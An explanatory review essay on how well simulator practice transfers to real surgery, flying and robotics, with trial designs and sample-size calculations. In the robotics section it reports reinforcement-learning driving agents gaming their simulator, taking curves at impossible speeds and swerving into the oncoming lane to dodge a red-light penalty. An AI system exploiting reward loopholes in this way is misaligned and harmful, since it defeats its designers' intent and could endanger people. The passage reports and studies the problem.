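Recent reviews still provide little evidence about patient outcomes, mainly because few trials measure them. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* (Li, Li and Yang, 2026) covers 30 randomised trials with 1,247 participants. Simulator training greatly improved skill scores and shortened operations, but only three trials reported complications or blood loss.

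*Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* (Bhardwaj, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, two of which looked at patient outcomes. Both examined the use of models to plan particular operations, not whether trained surgeons harm fewer patients. The review includes the study of the SIMULATE course but not the SIMULATE trial, which has some of the best evidence on complications in the field. *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair*, a systematic review, found 24 publications, none of which showed that skills carried over to real operations or that patients benefited.

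The strongest recent evidence of a benefit is from eye surgery. *Impact of extended reality (XR) simulation on ophthalmology training outcomes* combined four studies and found lower odds of complications during surgery among trainees who had used simulators (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.63 to 0.82). The odds of tearing the thin membrane behind the eye's lens, a serious complication of cataract surgery, were also lower (odds ratio 0.63). But the evidence on these tears mixes randomised trials with studies of past hospital records. When a hospital buys a simulator, it may also change how it selects patients or supervises trainees, which makes the simulator's own effect hard to isolate from the records.

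Reviewers can also reach different conclusions about the same field. Miutescu (2026) looked at 30 studies of endoscopy training with 901 clinicians and concluded that virtual reality training improves patient safety. The Cochrane reviewers accepted only randomised or nearly randomised trials that tested trainees on real patients. The trials that reported on harmful events found none in either group. This is reassuring, but it can't show that one kind of training prevents more harm than the other. The replacement trials that reported on harm covered just 72 procedures, so by the 3/n rule given above, they could rule out only a rate of harmful events higher than about 4%.

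In the hernia trial, SIMULATE and Seymour's trial, an experienced surgeon supervised the trainees and could intervene. Similar numbers of patients could therefore have been injured in each group even if one group was much more dangerous, and the low rates of harm are partly evidence for supervised live practice. None of these trials shows how well a surgeon trained only on a simulator would operate alone, and a trial to test this would be hard to justify.

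### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could test whether simulator practice can replace practice on patients without leaving a novice alone with a patient. In a colonoscopy study, one group of trainees would do 160 supervised cases, the median number doctors needed in Cohen's trial. A second group would do 80 and spend the time saved on a simulator with equally good teachers. Both groups would then do 50 more cases, with a supervisor who didn't know how they had trained and who stepped in when necessary. Assessors would judge recordings of these 50 cases, and every takeover would count as a failure. A third group could go straight from the simulator to the 50 assessed cases, to test whether the early live cases are needed at all.

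The aim would be to show that the simulator group is not worse by more than some margin. If p is the failure rate among conventionally trained doctors and d is the largest increase in it that patients should have to accept, the number of procedures needed in each group is roughly

n = 10.5 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The 10.5 comes from choosing to give the trial a 90% chance of showing that simulator training is good enough if the two kinds of training are equal, and only a 2.5% chance if simulator training is worse by the full margin. The margins in the table and the 3% complication rate are illustrative.

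| Outcome | Rate after usual training | Largest acceptable increase | Procedures per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case below the required standard | 10% | 5 percentage points | 760 |
| Any complication | 3% | 1 percentage point | 6,100 |
| Bile duct injury (gallbladder removal) | 0.3% | 0.1 percentage points | 63,000 |

These numbers are right only if every procedure is independent. Cases by the same trainee resemble each other, so researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per trainee and r measures how alike they are. With 50 cases each and r at 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. For the first row, a trial would then need about 2,600 procedures and 53 trainees in each group. SIMULATE recruited almost that many trainees but lost 31% of them. With similar losses, a two-group trial would need to recruit about 150.

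Losses and careless scoring would be especially damaging here, because the aim is to show that two methods are about equally good. Sloppy measurement makes the groups look more alike, which can help the new method in this kind of trial. In most other trials, it makes it harder to show that a new method works.

A trial of replacement in colonoscopy is easily feasible. For bile duct injury, a trial would need more than 2,500 trainees doing 50 operations each, even without the multiplier. Researchers would probably have to introduce simulators at hospitals in a random order and track injuries through national records. A smaller trial could study the mistake that leads to the injury. Before anyone cut a duct, the resident would have to say which duct it was and how sure they were. Wrong answers should be much more common than injuries, and the supervisor could correct each one before it caused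 harm.

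## Do pilots trained in simulators match those trained in aircraft?

Flight schools can measure how much live practice a simulator replaces, which surgical trials rarely do. An instructor can keep simulator-trained students flying until they meet a set standard, and the flying they still need is the practice the simulator didn't replace.

### Flying hours saved

The transfer effectiveness ratio is the number of aircraft hours saved per simulator hour. *Optimizing Simulator-Aircraft Mix for U.S. Army Initial Entry Rotary Wing Training* (Stewart, Dohme and Nullmeyer, 1999) describes a small experiment that lets us calculate it. Six student helicopter pilots spent 7.5 hours in a simulator before they began flying, and six classmates with similar aptitude scores spent none. The simulator group passed an early check flight after an average of 17.5 hours in the helicopter, while the other group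 took 19.22 hours. The ratio is (19.22 − 17.5) / 7.5, or 0.23, so each simulator hour saved about 14 minutes of flying.

The ratio normally falls as students spend longer in the simulator. Stewart and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures that count practice attempts instead of hours.

| Attempts in the simulator | Attempts saved in the aircraft | Ratio for all attempts | Ratio for the last ten |
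|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 23 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Students first learn things that are the same in the simulator and the aircraft, such as where the instruments are, what order to do things in and roughly how far to move a control. After that, most of what they still have to learn is what the simulator reproduces badly or leaves out, so more simulator practice can't teach it.

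Bickley (1980), whose model the Army report describes, assumed that each extra simulator hour removes a constant share of the flying that a simulator is able to replace. In symbols,

y = c + (y₀ − c)e^(−kx)

where y is the flying a student still needs after x hours in the simulator, y₀ is the flying needed with no simulator at all, and k sets how quickly the benefit runs out. The remaining term, c, is the flying that students need however long they spend in the simulator. Bickley fitted this curve to data on student private pilots from 1973 and got 44.3 hours for y₀ and 37.6 for c. By that estimate, the simulator could never have saved more than 6.7 hours, or 15% of the flying.

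For a school that only wants to save money, c matters less than the cost of the next hour. The 1973 simulator cost 73% as much per hour as the aircraft, so it stopped saving money after about four hours, when each further hour saved less than 0.73 hours of flying. The Army put its costs at about $75 an hour for a helicopter simulator and $400 for the helicopter, so simulator time saves money until the latest hour saves only about 0.19 hours of flying. But c matters more for whether simulators can replace live practice, and few studies give students enough simulator time to estimate it.

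Better machines and better teaching can presumably lower c. Diehl and Ryan (1977) found a median ratio of 1.0 in programmes with a properly designed simulator course and 0.43 in those without one. In a later Army project, students qualifying on the Apache attack helicopter needed about 25 hours in the aircraft after 56 in a simulator, compared with 45 after 28 under the ordinary course. The extra 28 simulator hours therefore saved about 20 hours of flying, a ratio of 0.71, even though both groups had already had a lot of simulator practice. These students could already fly and were learning a complicated new helicopter, so much of what they had to learn was probably procedure.

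*Transfer of Training from Flight Training Devices to Flight for Ab-Initio Pilots* (Macchiarella, Arban and Doherty, 2006) reports that Stewart's group replaced 7.8 hours of flying with nine hours in a simulator. The Army's 1999 report gives seven hours, because bad weather reduced the nine hours of flying that the researchers had planned to replace. Dividing seven by nine gives 0.78, which looks like a transfer ratio but is only the exchange of hours that resulted from the researchers' plan and the weather. When the researchers counted the attempts that students needed to reach the standard in the helicopter, the average transfer ratio was 0.23, so it took about four simulator attempts to save one in the air.

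The exchange did no visible harm. None of the ten students who took part failed the course or had to repeat any of it, and their grades at the end of the first phase were only slightly lower than their classmates', a difference that could easily be chance. But they had the rest of that phase to catch up, and ten students is a very small sample. Even if the exchange caused a quarter of students to fail, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten would fail.

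The US Air Force made a similar exchange in 2019. According to Bolinger (2019), in *Virtual reality-heavy course speeds up Air Force helicopter pilot training*, a new helicopter course cut nearly 18 hours of flying and added 38 hours in virtual reality. Its first six students graduated six weeks earlier than they would have on the old 28-week course, but the school had again chosen the hours in advance.

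### Beginners who trained mostly on the ground

Macchiarella and colleagues randomly assigned 38 university students, who had flown for an average of about 15 minutes each, to one of two private pilot courses. One course took place entirely in aircraft. The other was a version of the mixed course described earlier, with 60% of its 69.7 hours in a ground device and about 28 hours in the air. The device had a real Cessna cockpit and a 220-degree wraparound screen, but it did not move.

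Students on the mixed course had to perform each task to the official standard in the device before trying it in the aircraft. Instructors then counted how many attempts each student needed to meet the same standard in the air. According to the researchers' transfer ratios, the students who had practised in the device needed fewer attempts at 33 of 34 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for 18.

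The mixed group's largest advantage was in normal landings, for which it needed 5.1 attempts in the aircraft on average, compared with 20.8 for the group that only flew. It also needed about half as many attempts to recover properly from a stall. Practice on the ground made little difference to soft-field take-offs or to recovering from unusual attitudes by instruments alone.

The ratio for landings was 2.1, which would mean that one landing in the device saved two in the Cessna. A simulated landing could teach more than a real one, since an instructor can pause it to discuss it. But a student in an aircraft has to land at the end of every flight, ready or not, which may have inflated the number of attempts in the group that only flew. The instructors who counted the attempts also knew which course each student was taking. And the researchers filled in nearly 10% of the data with group averages,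 which makes the results look more consistent than they were.

Even so, the savings in landings and stalls are large, and the students made the attempts in a real aircraft. The experiment is good evidence that beginners can make many of their early mistakes on the ground, but weaker evidence that the two groups ended up equally good, because Macchiarella and colleagues didn't compare their flying after they qualified.

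Testing in a real aircraft is important because a second simulator may share the faults of the first. In an experiment reviewed in the Army report, Edwards and Hubbard (1991) had some trainees practise intercepting other aircraft on a cheap F-16 simulator while others spent the same time in class. When tested in a more advanced F-16 simulator, the first group was proficient at 2.7 types of interception on average and the second at 1.5. If both simulators made the aircraft too easy to control, trainees could learn a bad habit on one and get a good score for it on the other. Most of the recent studies that Neal and colleagues reviewed have this weakness.

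Neal and colleagues describe a study by Taylor and others in which 75 pilots took an instrument flying check in a desktop device, a larger training device or an aircraft, then a second check in an aircraft. The three groups did about equally well, but the first check did not predict the second. One check, even in an aircraft, may therefore be weak evidence of a particular pilot's skill.

In the early 1990s, Rakip and colleagues surveyed experienced crews and commanders who flew the MH-53J, a complex Air Force helicopter, about new crew members posted to their units. They reported that new members who had trained partly in an advanced simulator took two or three months to reach operational standard, while those who had trained only in the helicopter took up to a year. They rated the helicopter-only group higher only for handling the aircraft, in which that group had more hours. These are opinions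 about people who trained at different times, so other changes may explain part of the gap. But they fit the other evidence well. Simulators seem best at teaching procedures and coordination, and least good at teaching how a particular machine handles.

### Upset recovery in a real aircraft

Handling matters most in an upset, when an aircraft gets into an attitude that could make the pilot lose control, such as a steep dive or a roll past the vertical. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) reports that loss of control caused nearly 40% of deaths in airline accidents from 1998 to 2007. Airline pilots can't legally practise aerobatics in an airliner, and most have never been upside down in any aircraft, so they depend heavily on simulators for this training.

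Rogers and colleagues twice ran the add-on trial described earlier, which tested a course of classes and desktop practice on Microsoft Flight Simulator. Both times, the participants were university students who had instrument ratings but no aerobatic experience. Each student sat in a real aircraft with eyes closed while a safety pilot put it into an upset. The students then opened their eyes and tried to return to level flight while losing as little height as possible.

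In the first attempt, trained students pulled harder out of dives and often used the throttle sooner, but they lost at least as much height as untrained students, and slightly more in three of the four upsets. Rogers and colleagues thought the students were too used to gentle flying to move the controls as far as they needed to. They also blamed their own course. For example, they had taught students to level the wings before pulling out of a dive, but a pilot who rolls slowly loses less height by doing both at once.

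They improved the course and repeated the experiment in a Super Decathlon, a small aerobatic aircraft, with 25 trained and 26 untrained students. Later that year, Leland, Rogers and colleagues added a third group of 25 (*An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training*, 2009). These students had the same classes but spent part of their simulator time in a centrifuge, a cockpit on a rotating arm that presses the pilot into the seat as a real dive recovery would.

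| Upset | Desktop group | Centrifuge group | Untrained group | Best in safety-pilot training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 565 | 600 | 728 | 220 |
| Nose high, upright | 331 | 213 | 340 | −50 |
| Nose low, inverted | 949 | 885 | 1,069 | 350 |
| Nose high, inverted | 382 | 368 | 465 | −30 |

The figures are feet of height lost, as averages for the three groups of students, and a negative number is a gain.

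In the nose-low upright upset, the desktop group lost 163 feet less altitude than the untrained group (95% confidence interval roughly 90 to 236 feet). The desktop group also did significantly better in the nose-low inverted upset, but not in the two nose-high upsets. Some of the benefit may come from experience rather than the classes, since the desktop group had flown an average of 201 hours and the untrained group 161.

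The averages leave out the worst failures. In the nose-low inverted upset, the safety pilot had to take over from six of the 25 desktop students and eight of the 26 untrained ones, because the aircraft was about to exceed its maximum safe speed. This difference could easily be chance. I give this result more weight than the average height lost, since a student who had to be rescued might have broken up the aircraft if alone.

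Leland and colleagues expected the centrifuge group to do best, but overall it did about as well as the desktop group. It lost significantly less height than the desktop group only in the nose-high upright upset. The comparison was unfair to the centrifuge group, because motion sickness and scheduling problems limited those students to an average of 2.5 of their planned five hours, and some finished up to four weeks before their test flight. The desktop students had practised every week for ten weeks and flew soon afterwards. Two of the four researchers worked for the centrifuge's manufacturer, which makes the lack of a clear advantage more believable. The result also agrees with *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices*, an Army review by Stewart, Johnson and Howse, which found that simulator motion may improve performance in the simulator but doesn't seem to affect transfer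 to the aircraft.

Both teams point out that trained students lost far more height than experienced pilots need to. In the nose-low upright upset, the students lost an average of 565 or 600 feet, compared with 220 feet for experienced pilots. But this comparison exaggerates the gap, because 220 feet is not an average. It is the smallest loss recorded while experienced pilots rehearsed the upsets to prepare as safety pilots, and they may have known which upset was coming. It may not be the best possible recovery either, because Rogers and colleagues did not study optimal recoveries systematically. A better benchmark would be the average for aerobatic pilots who took the same test as the students.

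More importantly, these trials tested simulator training as an addition to other training, and no group learned to recover in a real aircraft. Rogers and colleagues conclude that desktop training is a "prelude and complement" to real aerobatic experience, not a substitute. They may well be right, but their experiments didn't test this. They cite a study in which Gawron tested five groups of airline pilots, with different amounts of upset training and aerobatic experience, in a Learjet modified to handle like an airliner. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. Leland and colleagues accept that nobody has firmly linked aerobatic training to successfully recovering an airliner.

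In Aviation Week's *Safety Experts Emphasize On-Aircraft Upset Training*, Scott Glaser of the training company Flight Research argues that at least part of the training must take place in an aircraft because pilots think and react differently in real flight. The three hours of in-aircraft upset training that European rules require for most new airline pilots are a reasonable precaution, but the experiments don't show how much those hours add.

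### Simulators that are wrong near a stall

The desktop software helped most in the nose-low upsets, perhaps because it simulated them more accurately. It was fairly accurate in the middle of the Decathlon's range of speeds and loads, where pilots recover from a fast dive, but much less accurate near a stall, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recovering from a nose-high upset fly slowly, close to a stall, so the students had practised these recoveries on software that responded wrongly. To recover from one kind of stall in the real aircraft, for example, a pilot only has to ease the stick forward slightly for a moment. In the software, the pilot had to push until the aircraft was weightless and hold it there for a second or two.

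Simulator practice can cause negative transfer. In one of the Army's helicopter experiments, students who had practised coping with an engine failure in a hover in the simulator needed more attempts to learn it in the real helicopter than students who hadn't. The simulator group had only ten students, so the difference could have been due to chance. After the Army improved the simulator's visuals and flight model, the next group benefited from simulator practice on all eight manoeuvres. Stewart, Dohme and Nullmeyer (2002) also report in *U.S. Army Initial Entry Rotary-Wing Transfer of Training Research* that transfer generally increased as the simulator improved.

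A crash in 2001 suggests how dangerous negative transfer could be. American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, flew into the wake of another airliner soon after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off, and 265 people died. The NTSB blamed his unnecessary and excessive use of the rudder, and listed the design of the rudder controls and parts of the airline's upset training as contributing factors. In one exercise, the simulator rolled the aircraft steeply to imitate a wake and briefly suppressed the aircraft's response to the controls. The NTSB thought this could have led the first officer to overestimate the effects of a wake and how strongly he should react. The exercise taught pilots something false about the aircraft, though nobody can know what he would have done without it.

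Engineers normally build a simulator's model of flight by measuring how the real aircraft responds and adjusting the model until it matches within set limits. This works well for ordinary flying but is harder for full stalls, because flight data may be difficult to get and an aircraft may not stall the same way twice. Until recently, American standards concentrated on the approach to a stall, up to the point where a stick shaker rattles the controls as a warning. Beyond that point, the standard model of a Boeing 737 behaved like a perfectly symmetrical aircraft, pitching up and down but hardly rolling. Yet US airlines had to start training pilots to recover from full stalls by 2019, almost always in simulators.

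Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, compared this standard model with three others in an advanced 737 simulator. Boeing built the first from flight data on hundreds of real stalls. Another firm built the second without such data, using computer calculations, wind tunnel tests of similar aircraft and the advice of a test pilot who had often stalled a 737. The third was the standard model with random rolling added, a simple way to make a stall harder to control.

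Nine test pilots tried all four without knowing which was which. On average they "somewhat agreed" that any of them could be used for training, but they disagreed about how a real 737 behaves. One remembered rolls of up to 90 degrees in high-altitude stalls, while another said the aircraft never rolled more than 10 or 15 degrees. Most thought the simulator shook too little in a stall, although the researchers had already more than doubled the shaking. Such disagreement among experts who have stalled the aircraft makes their opinions a weak basis for a model, but real stalls vary, so each pilot may have remembered accurately.

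The researchers then divided 45 airline pilots into three groups. One practised on the standard model, one on the model built from flight data and one on the model built without it. Every pilot took a final check on the model built from flight data. The groups did about equally well, and the average pilot in each met the highest standard. They differed on some measures. For example, recovery times at low altitude differed by 2.8 seconds between the groups trained on the two new models. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that training pilots on a model built without flight data is feasible.

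That seems right for teaching the steps of the procedure. But the final check was in the same simulator, with only the model changed, so it couldn't detect any fault that all the models shared. One such fault is that a simulator can't reproduce the forces of a violent recovery. In a simulated stall at high altitude, one pilot pitched up and down so sharply that the load on a real aircraft would have swung by more than the force of gravity. A pilot in a simulator barely feels these swings and may not learn to stop causing them.

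Training can also teach a bad habit even when the simulator's model is perfect. For years, airlines taught pilots to respond to a stall by adding power and losing as little height as possible. They now teach pilots to push the nose down first and accept the loss of height, because a wing will not recover until it meets the air at a shallower angle. Pilots who had practised the old method many times had to unlearn it. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, pilots had to hold the aircraft in the approach to a stall until it stalled completely. The researchers turned off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, during that part so that pilots would not practise ignoring it.

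### Surprise

In most training, pilots know what is about to happen. The students in the Decathlon had their eyes closed, but they knew an upset was coming. An airline pilot who encounters an upset usually isn't expecting one, and first has to work out what has gone wrong.

Schroeder and colleagues therefore gave each of their 45 airline pilots a stall without warning. They told the pilots that they would fly a familiarisation approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington and should expect to abandon the landing near the ground. At 2,100 feet, the simulator produced a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds, which made the aircraft stall. Every pilot later agreed or strongly agreed that the stall had been a surprise.

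All 45 pilots recovered from the stall, though some barely did. One rolled to 90 degrees, and one lost nearly 1,700 of the roughly 1,950 feet between the aircraft and the ground. Only ten followed the full procedure. Nineteen completed its most important step, which is to keep pushing the nose down until the warning stops. Twenty-two pushed a rudder pedal an inch or more during the stall, although the procedure's designers had deliberately left out the rudder. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it, and afterwards couldn't explain why.

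The researchers had briefed the pilots on the correct procedure, but the surprise stall apparently came before the pilots practised it in the simulator, so the result is not evidence that simulator practice failed. It shows that knowing the procedure was not enough, even for pilots with years of airline experience. After practice, the average pilot performed well, but on stalls that were announced in advance. The study did not end with a second surprise stall, so we can't tell how much the practice would have helped in an unexpected one.

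The result also weakens the idea that experience in real aircraft solves the problem. Only ten of the 45 pilots followed the procedure, so at least 18 of the 28 with aerobatic experience did not. The researchers marked strictly and the scenario was extreme, so some of those pilots may have made only small mistakes.

Casner and others (2013), cited by Schroeder and colleagues, tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. Their results suggest that pilots who rehearse an emergency as a set exercise learn to handle that exercise, but may not manage as well when a similar problem arises in an unfamiliar way. This is a reason to vary the exercises rather than to avoid simulators, which are well suited to creating surprises.

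Making practice less predictable may help. Landman and colleagues (2018) found that pilots who had practised varied, unpredictable problems coped better with a later surprise than pilots whose practice had been predictable. The surprise also took place in a simulator, so the study doesn't show that such practice prepares pilots for a real emergency.

Pilots may not be able to judge this themselves. Kochan and colleagues surveyed pilots who had trained for upsets in the modified Learjet. The pilots thought their ability had greatly improved, but most could not remember various details of what the course had taught them. A pilot's confidence is therefore poor evidence of skill, though forgetting these details doesn't prove that they would fly badly, since people can often do things they can't describe.

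### A direct comparison

To find out whether simulators can replace upset training in aircraft, researchers would need to compare the two directly. They could randomly assign pilots to ten hours in a simulator, ten hours in an aerobatic aircraft, or five hours in each, with the same classes for everyone. The pilots would agree in advance that some flights might include an emergency. Several months later, they would fly what they believed was a different exercise, in an aircraft like the modified Learjet. A safety pilot who didn't know how they had trained would then create an upset at a safe height.

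Takeovers by the safety pilot should be the main measure, and height lost a secondary one. By the statistical standard of the proposed colonoscopy trial, researchers would need about 130 pilots per group to rule out simulator-trained pilots losing 50 feet more height, if results varied about as much as in the Decathlon. To rule out a rise of ten percentage points in takeovers, the trial would need about 380 pilots per group, if the safety pilot had to take over from 24% of pilots, as in the desktop group's worst upset. This would be expensive, but much easier than a trial of bile duct injuries.

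For beginners, the most useful number is c, the flying hours that no amount of simulator practice removes. A flight school could give groups of students 0, 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours in a good modern simulator, then train them all in aircraft until examiners who didn't know their groups judged that they had met the same standard. If the flying hours needed levelled off at 25 as simulator time increased, the school would know that students were learning something in those hours that its simulator could not teach, and could look at which tasks they were still getting wrong.

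If airlines had instructors record every time they took the controls during a pilot's first 50 landings in a new airliner, regulators could compare pilots from zero flight time courses with those who had first practised in an empty aircraft. This would not require an experiment, but the comparison would have to allow for differences in experience. Instructors should also record verbal corrections, since an instructor who speaks up early may never need to take over.

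## How well robots trained in simulation perform in the real world

A robot's policy can get a thousand years of simulated practice in about a day if its designers run enough copies at once, more than any student pilot could get in a lifetime. Researchers can then load the finished policy onto a real machine and let it act alone. Robots are therefore a better test than pilots or surgeons of how much simulated practice can teach.

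### The reality gap

Policies trained in simulation usually perform worse in the real world because the two environments differ, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. Friction may differ, so a mug that stays put in a simulated gripper may slide out of a real one. Contact is harder to simulate, because forces change abruptly when hard objects touch, and a peg that is a millimetre out of place may drop into its hole or jam. Real machines also respond with a delay. A policy trained with instant responses will steer, detect no effect yet, steer more and overshoot. Real camera images also contain glare, blur and clutter that simulated ones often lack.

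A reinforcement learning agent tends to find and exploit a simulator's faults. Suppose a simulator correctly models 999 ways of driving round a bend but wrongly lets a car take the bend at 150 km/h in the thousandth. That one gives the best time, so training will favour it. A policy's simulated score is its true score plus the simulator's error, so training for the highest simulated score tends to select policies whose scores the simulator overestimates. More practice gives the agent more chances to find these policies.

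*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes simulated cars that exploited gaps in their simulator while training on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Early versions took sharp curves at impossible speeds because the simulator put no limit on the tyres' grip. After the researchers added a limit, the cars exploited the way the simulator handled red lights. It marked each red light with a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it, so some cars pulled into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line without penalty. That manoeuvre could kill someone on a real street. When the researchers tested a policy in a second simulator and watched 110 of its red-light violations, about 16% were of this kind.

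### Fitting the simulator to the real machine

One remedy is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator until it matches. Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot arm in *One Phase Is Enough*. They made the real arm's joints swing back and forth at changing speeds, recorded the motion, and gave the simulated arm the same commands. A program then adjusted the simulated arm's friction and motor settings until the two arms moved alike. They also measured the camera's exact position.

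Measuring a robot carefully can be enough by itself to make a policy trained in simulation work in the real world. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) describes a drone project in which Azzam and colleagues modelled the drone's dynamics so carefully that a policy trained on the model succeeded in 90% of real tests. But such a policy may fail when the robot wears or meets conditions that nobody measured.

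Truong and colleagues, whose work Díez and Aznar also review, instead used a crude simulator, arguing that a detailed one is slow and gives the learner more false details to rely on. Their policy learned only which way to go and how fast, and the robot's own controller worked out the movements. This works when the robot already has a good controller and the task doesn't depend on fine details of contact.

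### Varying the simulator at random

Designers can also vary the simulator so much during training that the real world looks like one more variation. This is called domain randomisation. At the start of each practice run, the program draws new values for things such as friction, mass, delay and lighting. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward,

J(π) = E[R(π, s)], with s drawn from p,

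where s is one combination of simulator settings, p is the distribution from which the program draws it, and R(π, s) is the total reward the policy earns there.

For example, suppose there are only two settings, a dry road and a wet road, and two policies. The fast policy skids off every wet road.

| Policy | Dry road | Wet road | Average if half the roads are wet | Average if a tenth are wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
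| Fast | 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| Cautious | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Training only on dry roads would produce the fast policy. If half the roads are wet, training produces the cautious policy, which also has a better chance on a real road of unknown grip. But if only a tenth are wet, it produces the fast policy again, because good results on common roads outweigh disasters on rare ones in the average. Designers can prevent this with a larger penalty for skidding. If a skid scores −200 instead of 0, the fast policy's average falls to 70. Whether designers add wet roads or raise the penalty, they have to think of wet roads before training starts.

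Random variation also has a drawback, since the cautious policy loses 20 points on dry roads. A policy that could detect how much grip it had might score 100 on dry roads and 80 on wet ones. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies of this kind, which estimate the physics from the robot's recent movements. When a real robot arm had to push a box to a target, these policies did better than one trained on random variation alone, although the best way to train the estimator differed between tasks.

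Even small variations can matter a great deal. Sisask and colleagues multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, the cars steered too much or too little in the second simulator and made no meaningful progress. Varying the images can also help. Díez and Aznar describe how Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone on mostly unrealistic synthetic images with widely varying surfaces and lighting. The drone could then avoid obstacles in real indoor flight.

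### Correcting the simulator with real data

A third remedy is to add a small amount of real data. Díez and Aznar trained a navigation system for a cheap wheeled robot on 45,225 simulated images and 4,556 real ones. The system classified nearly 91% of real test images correctly, much better than systems trained on either set alone, and then guided the robot along a real corridor.

Other methods need the robot to attempt the task. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Chebotar and colleagues, which uses a few real attempts to adjust the range of simulator settings. Unlike images of a corridor, which provide feedback without risk, a real attempt provides feedback on the robot's own actions, but the robot has to follow a policy its designers already suspect is wrong. Yao and colleagues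 use no real data. They vary the parts of the image that least affect the policy's steering, and their small robot cars drove further on unfamiliar tracks than cars trained with ordinary random variation.

### Robots tested in 2026

Marangola and colleagues trained a robot arm by reinforcement learning directly on simulated camera images. Most roboticists use two stages. They first train a teacher policy that knows exactly where every object is, then a student that copies the teacher but sees only images. On a real arm, the direct method picked up a cube in all 20 attempts, and the two-stage method also succeeded every time. The direct method pushed a T-shaped block into position in 76.7% of attempts, compared with 30% for the two-stage method, and put a peg into a hole with 2 mm to spare in 66.7%, compared with 23.3%. In the simulator, the methods had differed by less than six percentage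 points on every task, so the simulated scores did not predict these gaps. These figures are for the best of three training runs, and a typical run would probably do somewhat worse.

*AffordSim* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained five systems to copy demonstrations that software had produced in simulation. The software works out which part of an object to hold (the body of a mug, for example, if the handle has to go on a hook), plans the movement and keeps the attempts that succeed. Each trained system then had ten attempts at each of four real-world tasks. The best, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence called π0.5, succeeded in 25% of its attempts, while three simpler systems averaged 8% or less. With only 40 attempts, the true rate for π0.5 could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%.

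In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated demonstrations with real ones for training a humanoid robot. They photographed a room with a smartphone and built a simulated copy of it. A person then steered the simulated robot through each task 15 times, and software adapted those recordings to new positions. In one task, the robot had to walk to a table, pick up a banana and put it in a basket. It succeeded in 7 of 20 real attempts (35%) after training on 100 simulated demonstrations, and in 8 of 20 (40%) after training on 100 real ones. A difference of one attempt is too small to show which kind is better. Over three tasks, the average success rate was 43.3% with simulated demonstrations and 46.7% with real ones.

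The simulated demonstrations were quicker to make, though. Collecting fifty successful demonstrations of the banana task took 34 minutes in simulation and 81 minutes by remote control of the real robot, not counting the roughly seven hours the researchers spent building the simulated room and its objects. With 800 simulated demonstrations per task, average success rose to 66.7%. When the researchers moved the starting points or the objects, or changed which object went where, robots trained on a larger simulated set succeeded in 69% of attempts, compared with 23% for those trained on 100 real demonstrations. The simulated set covered the new arrangements and the real one didn't, so this is evidence that simulation makes it easier to cover more situations, not that each simulated demonstration is better.

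| Task | Success in simulator | Success on real robot | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube (Marangola and colleagues) | 99.7% | 100% | 20 |
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 99.3% | 76.7% | 30 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 82.3% | 66.7% | 30 |
| Put a banana on a plate (Li and colleagues, π0.5) | 93% | 40% | 10 |
| Pour from a scoop into a bowl | 67% | 30% | 10 |
| Put a cup on a shelf | 61% | 20% | 10 |
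| Hang a mug on a rack | 34% | 10% | 10 |
| Carry a banana to a basket (Yang and colleagues, 100 simulated demonstrations) | 39% | 35% | 20 |

He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Skill2Real*, used simulation to teach language models how to do tasks rather than how to move. A model controls the robot by writing short programs that call ready-made functions, such as one for getting a camera view. GPT-5.6 Sol practised in simulation, and other copies of it worked out why attempts had failed and kept only the lessons that helped in further tests. The lessons went into a library of written advice and code, which the researchers froze before the real test. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, then controlled a real arm on four tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 27.5% without the library and 78.75% with it. The rates with the library were 95% for moving an object into a container,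 85% for sorting, 85% for arranging numbered cubes into a sum and 50% for putting something in a drawer and closing it.

The real robot already had its own software for perception and movement, so much of the reality gap did not arise. The result shows that task knowledge can transfer well from simulation, but it provides little evidence about whether motor skills can.

### Vision, contact and planning

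Success rates vary so much partly because tasks differ in how many steps they have and how much error they allow. A robot that completes each of five steps 90% of the time will finish the whole task in only 59% of attempts. A gripper that is a centimetre off can still pick up a cube, but it can't fit a peg into a hole with 2 mm to spare. The projects also used different robots and learning systems, so comparing one project's 25% with another's 78.75% doesn't show which has the better simulator.

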